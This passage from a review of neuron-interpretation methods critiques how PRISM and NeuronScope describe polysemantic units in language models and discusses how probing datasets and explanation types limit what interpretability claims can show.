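PRISM applies a similar idea to language models. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sample 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations. A sentence-embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means groups the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. PRISM measures polysemanticity by the average similarity of the five descriptions, where low similarity indicates several meanings. Its descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron included both quantities and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had listed that neuron as possibly having a single meaning.

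A language model wrote ten texts to test each description. The score is AUC, calculated as in CoSy, with 1,000 random texts as the control set.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small features | Gemma Scope features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best competing method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

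Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first row, but it compares the best of PRISM's five descriptions with a single description from each competitor. Taking the highest of five scores would raise the figure even if all five descriptions were equally good. If a unit had the five meanings that PRISM lists, texts about each should activate it, so the average score is the better test of the whole set. By average score, PRISM roughly equals the best competitor on GPT-2 XL and does worse elsewhere. Using more clusters raised the best score and lowered the average, which suggests that some of the extra descriptions split patterns that belonged together.

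Kopf and colleagues also conclude that neurons are easier to interpret than sparse-autoencoder features. This conclusion is doubtful because the score counts a tie as a failure. A sparse feature may be zero for both texts in many pairs, which would lower its score even if its description is good.

Seven people rated how varied the meanings of eight units were, and their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's measure. The number of meanings is less certain, since the method always looks for five. PRISM also covers only the top 1 per cent of activations, and its descriptions fitted weaker activations less well. It can therefore describe several meanings of a unit instead of one without covering more of the activation range.

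*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of a neuron's meanings vary. GPT-4o writes a broad explanation of the texts that activate a neuron most, then splits it into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions without a preset number of groups. For each group, GPT-4o revises the most typical condition up to five times. In each round it proposes eight candidates, and a language model trained to simulate neurons scores them by how well they predict the neuron's activations.

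Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons per layer, in four layers of each of three models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. The baseline for these gains is NeuronScope without revision. The paper compares NeuronScope with another research group's method only by showing descriptions side by side, without scores, so there is little evidence for the claim that it outperforms earlier methods.

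The side-by-side descriptions also cast doubt on the number of meanings NeuronScope finds. For one Llama neuron, the older method gave the names of American university towns such as Corvallis and Pullman. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the word "Rolla", which is one of these towns; towns known for an institution or event; and the name of any populated place in the world. The third description includes the first two, which would be redundant if it were right. This can happen because NeuronScope clusters statements about the neuron instead of the texts that activate it, so two differently worded guesses about the same texts may count as two meanings.

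### How the probing dataset limits an explanation

If the three images with wheels were missing from the invented example, the correlation for "dog" would rise from 0.62 to 0.92. The unit would still respond to wheels, but no image in the dataset would show this. The strongest natural examples would mislead in the same way, although a reader who looked through the whole set might notice that it contained no vehicles.

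*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares explanations of the same model based on two parts of the Broden dataset, ADE20K with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103. The two sets led to very different explanations for all three methods tested, including Network Dissection. General patterns may be more stable than individual labels. When La Rosa and colleagues repeated their analysis with Pascal, which has no scene labels, the average overlap again fell from 0.28 in the lowest band to 0.09 in the highest. They do not claim that a given neuron would get the same formula from both datasets.

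*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a partial measure of how much a neuron's label depends on the dataset. The method draws many new datasets at random from the original, repeating some images and omitting others, and labels the neuron with each. The result is a probability for each label instead of a single answer. Each image is missing from about 37 per cent of the samples, so a label that depends on one image will change often. But if the original dataset has no lighthouses, the samples will not either, so a stable label may still be wrong. Comparing two independently collected datasets is a stricter test.

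Methods that don't use a probing dataset only partly avoid this limit. Among the feature visualisation methods, MACO still needs the average spectrum of real photographs, and VITAL needs reference images. The multifaceted method covers more meanings, but depends more on data because it uses clusters of real photographs to find different facets.

Carnemolla and colleagues find DEXTER's prompts without photographs, but the pretrained models they use in the search were trained on large collections of data. These collections probably have fewer gaps than Broden, though nobody can look through them to check. Searching for the highest activation also leaves out moderate activations, which a dataset would have included.

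### What each kind of explanation can claim

An optimised image shows that at least one input with its appearance strongly excites the unit, and running the image through the network confirms this. To claim that the image represents the unit's strongest responses to photographs, a researcher would need to find natural examples with the same pattern and no large group of strongly activating examples without it. Optimising several images from varied starting points can show that a unit has more than one facet, but not that these are all of its facets. Optimised images are also poorly suited to studying the rest of the activation range. An optimiser could aim for a moderate activation, but so many different images would produce one that a single result would reveal little.

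Written descriptions can make the widest claims, because words can express alternatives, exceptions and degrees. For example, "strongly for snow, weakly for dogs" covers two meanings at different activation levels. To support such a description, researchers would have to use it to predict activations on new inputs from the whole activation range, preferably from a second dataset. They should then check inputs that activate the unit but do not fit the description. If these have something in common, as a wheel and a car do when the description is "dog", the description has missed a meaning. If the description predicts accurately only for the strongest examples, it should be worded to cover only those.

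Synthesised samples support the claim that certain realistic inputs excite the unit, while a counterfactual pair supports a claim about what matters in one photograph. Extending either claim to inputs in general would require samples from many prompts, edits to many photographs, and real photographs with the same content that also excite the unit. Repeating the search with a second generator would help show whether the elements the samples share come from the unit or from the first generator. To cover weaker activations, researchers could generate images at several activation levels, as Wehrheim and colleagues did when they varied one unit at a time. They would also have to run each image back through the network to check that it produces the intended activation.
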